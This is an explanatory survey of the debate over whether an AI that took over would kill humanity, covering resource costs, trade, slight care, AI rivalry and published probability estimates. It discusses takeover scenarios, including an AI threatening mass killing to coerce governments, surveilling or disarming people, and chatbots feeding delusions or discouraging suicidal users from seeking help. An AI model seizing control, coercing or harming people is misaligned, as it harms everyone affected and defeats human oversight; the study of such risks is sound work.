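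A rough calculation supports his range. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could still reach places up to about 16 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the reachable region loses about three parts in 16 billion each year, or one part in five billion. A month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and the loss well below a billionth.

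According to the same notes, the AI could also keep people alive using fewer resources. It could wreck the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only about a trillionth of its resources. Anyone estimating what it would take to "spare humanity" therefore has to specify whether people keep the Earth or merely survive.

These fractions are tiny, but a billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies. An AI that is completely indifferent to us has no reason to give up even one, and Christiano doesn't claim otherwise. He argues that sparing us would take such a small share of the AI's resources that even a very slight preference for or against our survival would matter more to its decision than the resources would.

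### People as a threat

Soares argues that an AI might kill us because we could build a rival superintelligence, and this argument doesn't depend on the value of our resources. The AI could try to watch everyone and stop any such project, but some people would try to evade the monitoring, and Soares thinks killing us would be much easier.

Another participant in the discussion replies that policing people would take very few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and the guards would not use much more energy than the humans do. If each person's guards needed a kilowatt, guarding eight billion people would take eight trillion watts, or about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes a similar prediction that guarding against people would take few resources once AIs had a large enough advantage.

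Eight trillion watts is also about 40 percent of all the energy people use now. That would be a heavy burden for an AI that had just taken over and still ran on our power stations. Such an AI would also have the most to fear from a rival, since it would have had little time to build a lead. The reply therefore works well for a superintelligence that has had years to expand, but much less well for one in its first months.

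The AI might not have to kill anyone to remove the threat. One of Soares's readers suggests that it could destroy our technology instead, since eight billion people without factories or computers won't build a superintelligence. But the reader admits that this might be just as bad for most of us, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive.

### When sparing people becomes expensive

Christiano thinks that AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he considers several other causes more likely than an all-powerful AI taking our resources because it doesn't care about us.

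An AI that is not very powerful might kill people to take over. It might threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only way to stop them from fighting back, whereas a much stronger AI could make itself safe with a negligible part of its resources.

Some AIs might also have goals that would require them to give up an unusually large amount of what they want in order to spare us. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center, or be so impatient that even a month's delay seems a great loss. Redwood Research adds that impatience could also help people, since an impatient AI would care less about a takeover that takes years to bring benefits, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people instead.

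Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause. If all the AIs start expanding a few days later, they lose almost nothing, but one that starts a few days before its rivals may end up with a much larger share. Suppose that two equally strong AIs can each double their industry every week, and that one of them accepts a four-week delay to keep the Earth habitable. A single unopposed AI would lose one part in 60 billion from this delay. With a rival, the AI that waits ends up facing an opponent with sixteen times its capacity, which may be able to destroy it.

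In a war between AIs, people could still die from indifference, as a side effect of each side's hurry. But sparing them would require a greater sacrifice than in peacetime, perhaps too great even for an AI that would like them to live. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing on limits, much as countries sign arms treaties, but they would have to trust each other and include protections for people in the agreement.

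Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, no such war will develop, and the winning AI can spare us by giving up a tiny fraction of what it will own, though it will still need a reason to do so.

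## Whether trade or slight care would keep people alive

Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept Christiano's point that even a very weak reason to spare humanity could be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI would have to care about us only "a tiny amount" to give us anything, but in precisely the right way. They and their critics disagree about whether an AI would have any such reason, such as wanting something that people can sell or preferring that people live.

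### Trade

The AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser argued in the 2000s that self-interest would lead intelligent machines to cooperate with us. Katja Grace revived the idea in her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, which answers the common objection that AI wouldn't trade with us because nobody trades with ants. She argues that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, but we can't hire them because we can't talk to them, whereas a superintelligence could talk to us.

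The economic argument for trade is *comparative advantage*, Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his 2024 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
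| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Both countries gain because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. When they trade two buns for each hotdog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than if it made the hotdog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time.

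This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. Suppose instead that Freedonia could drive them out and use the land to support its own machines, which work for the same 45 hours at Freedonian speed. The machines would make 75 hotdogs, all of which Freedonia would keep. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of labour, while conquest gives it 45 more hours. If Freedonia doesn't care about the Sylvanians, trade is the better choice only if conquest takes more than 44 hours of effort. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

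Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that workers earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky compares selling our services to a superintelligence with trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for less. Growing one person's food takes roughly 10 kilowatts of sunlight. A solar panel that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would supply 2 kilowatts, so to earn that food, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than anything it could run on that power.

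After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful are there because some people like them. Soares thinks cows have survived partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He expects that a capable AI will be able to do this with people, and that it will prefer a better trading partner made from our atoms.

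Unlike horses, people own property, so someone whose labour is worthless can still live on rent or dividends. But this works only while somebody enforces property rights, and an AI that had taken over could decide not to. Trade would probably protect us best early on, when an AI still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories.

A stranger proposal is *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. People elsewhere in reality who kept control of their AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people in case it is in one. Christiano takes this seriously because sparing them would require so little of the AI. Soares replied that a related theory of cooperation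 had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, though he had not yet written out his reasons. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them to aliens.

### The case for slight care

An AI that preferred people to live wouldn't need to profit from them. Christiano bases his case for such a preference partly on how people behave. In his comments on Soares's post, he observes that most people would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of causes, such as protecting the environment and showing respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

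Christiano thinks there are many ways for an AI to pick up a similar concern for the civilization that created it. Preferences seem to form messily, which is part of why alignment is difficult, but it also makes it hard to be confident that an AI would have no concern for us at all. He could accept a 50 percent chance that it would care a little, but he thinks 10 percent is too low.

Soares answered that his post had never argued against slight care. The post explains why a truly indifferent AI would kill us. He acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that this doesn't show that we will probably die unless one also argues that the AI won't care about us. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing us.

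Another objection, from a reader of Ryan Greenblatt's notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, is that an AI could care slightly about people without spending even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples.

Whether this is right depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for the AI's other goals. Suppose the AI has resources R, sparing people takes a billionth of them, and human survival adds k to its score. If everything else contributes a score equal to R, the AI spares people only if k is greater than R divided by a billion. With four billion galaxies in reach, human survival would have to be worth more than four galaxies. Theorem 3 imposes this kind of condition. Now suppose everything else contributes the natural logarithm of R, so that each doubling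 of resources adds about 0.69 points. Losing a billionth of its resources then lowers the AI's score by a billionth of a point, however many resources it has. The AI would therefore spare people if their survival were worth more than about one 700-millionth of a doubling.

Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep us alive. Another reader estimates that such an AI could turn the eight tonnes of matter that might keep one person in minimal comfort into computers that do as much in a second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years.

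Greenblatt explains what would be enough to save people, but an AI might have only the weaker kind of preference. His critics think a highly capable mind would be unlikely to ignore the difference between one galaxy and four. People often ignore such differences, which is some evidence that intelligent agents can, but people are only one example and have never controlled resources on that scale.

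### Whether it would be the right kind of care

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could have many humanlike values without giving human welfare any weight. They imagine an AI that shares all our values except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. Another AI, with drives that resemble curiosity and conservation, might preserve people but edit them to suit its taste, much as conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could.

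Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how an AI might interpret a tiny preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that fitted a small energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people. They offer these cases as illustrations and don't predict any of them. They guess that an AI wouldn't acquire such a preference, because people's habit of caring about whatever they come across may be a quirk of our tribal past.

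These examples are better evidence that slight care could lead to a bad future than that it would lead to extinction, since people are still alive in the repeated day and under the permanent rule of the 2020s. Few preferences amount to caring about human flourishing in just the right way, but many less admirable ones would keep people alive. The dispute is also partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different, so he and Soares would both describe some of the edited humans as dead.

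*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records three speakers who argued that an AI's lack of interest or its curiosity would protect humanity. Of the two, only curiosity about us would give the AI some motive to spare us.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a superintelligence could investigate the world without feeling anything like human curiosity. If it did want interesting things, it could probably make more interesting minds out of our matter. An AI that valued us as history could keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. This last point seems strong, since a record would take far less matter and energy than a living population. The point about more interesting minds is weaker, because it assumes that the AI would put all its resources into whatever it found most interesting and none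 into variety.

A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI might instead respect the boundaries of beings who already exist. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there weren't any, but it would avoid harming or interfering with whoever was there, whether humans or octopus people. The commenter thinks an AI trained on human culture could easily acquire this norm and would build its successors to respect it too.

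Respect for the preferences of existing beings is a better hope than curiosity, because a curious AI might kill someone to make a more interesting creature out of their atoms, and such respect would rule that out. It also fits Gallow's point that an agent may care about what it does as well as about how things end up. But one of Greenblatt's readers objects that such respect is a narrow target, and that if we had good reason to expect it, most of the alignment problem would already be solved. An AI that had seized power against people's wishes would also have shown that its respect for them had limits, though it might still stop short of killing them, as many human conquerors have.

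### What critics and current models add

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, responds to the book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He objects to picturing an AI as a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. He argues that people will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a good reply to anyone who infers indifference from the number of possible minds. Goertzel also thinks that compassion tends to grow with intelligence, since mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. But nursing their young may explain mammals' compassion better than intelligence does.

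In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Svarc argues that agents' goals often become more varied as the agents become more capable. He speculates that an AI's goals might come to include deferring to people or avoiding violent conflict. He also compares AIs to nation-states, which pursue long-term goals and often clash with people, although this alone doesn't show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. The comparison is a little too comforting, because states consist of people and need them. Svarc's speculation shows that his opponents haven't ruled out benign goals, but not that such goals are likely.

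Current models usually behave as though they care about their users. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares argues that this is poor evidence of what they would do with more power. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily until people invented foods like Oreos. Before that, nobody watching them could have told whether they wanted health or just the taste. Likewise, an AI that cares about people could behave the same way as one that cares about something else that happens to score well in training.

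Soares therefore looks for cases where the two would behave differently. He says that if you ask a chatbot what to do about a user who shows signs of psychosis, it says to tell the user to get some sleep. But in some real conversations, chatbots have fed the user's delusions instead. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes similar inconsistency when suicidal young people confided in chatbots. Some chatbots did everything right, while others discouraged the young people from seeking help. Both before and after reading the book, the reviewer was unsure whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep us alive.

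Huntington's (2026) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Family Medicine* quotes a passage from the book that helps explain these failures, which says that a superintelligence might understand our sense of wonder without acting on it. The chatbots seem to show the same gap between knowing what is good for someone and doing it. But the gap doesn't prove that they have no concern for people. They would produce the same conversations if they had some concern but it was weaker than their tendency to please the user, and Christiano's argument requires only a weak concern. So these incidents are a good reason not to rely on a model's kindness when it conflicts with something else the model was trained to do, but they are little evidence of how an AI would act if it could spare people at almost no sacrifice.

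### How likely people think it is

The published estimates are hard to compare because they assume different things and count different outcomes. Christiano, for instance, assumes an AI takeover, whereas *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of Effective Altruism Forum polls from December 2025, asked what would happen given AGI.

| Source | Assuming | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Billions of people die | About 50% |
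| Greenblatt, comment on Soares's 2023 post | Misaligned AI takeover | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later about 20% |
| Greenblatt, autumn 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | Everyone dies within 300 years | About 25% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods | Everyone dies | Nearly certain |
| Forum poll, December 2025 | AGI | Mass loss of life | Median 15% |

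Someone who gives takeover a 30 percent chance and accepts Christiano's 50 percent would arrive at 15 percent, the same as the poll's median. Only 12 people answered that question, so the median is a weak measure of opinion. Respondents were also asked for the mildest outcome they would call doom, and about 80 percent of the 21 who answered did not count a peaceful loss of human control.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't express complete certainty. They mean it the way you would mean "you'll die" if you shouted it at a friend about to drink poison. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says Yudkowsky thinks AI takeover is more than 98 percent likely, and argues that his case doesn't support so high a figure. But a critic could accept that figure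 and still expect most people to survive a takeover.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research explain his estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction if AIs take over. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from deals with others. He also sees about a 20 percent chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or caught up in an industrial race. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight reason exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care much more than slightly, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. Extinction during the takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points, and AIs that actively want to kill people add about 4. He expects about half of all people to die on average, since many could die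 even if humanity survived.

This estimate depends mostly on Greenblatt's figure of 85 percent. One reader of the notes finds the reasoning sensible but would put the figure no higher than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argues that if developers had made an AI care about people in a lasting way, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that they failed. With the reader's figure, the chance that a slight reason exists and is enough falls from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. The argument is good against strong care but weaker against slight care, because an AI could care a little about people and still want power much more.

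Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what anyone does. Christiano says much the same, because he considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.
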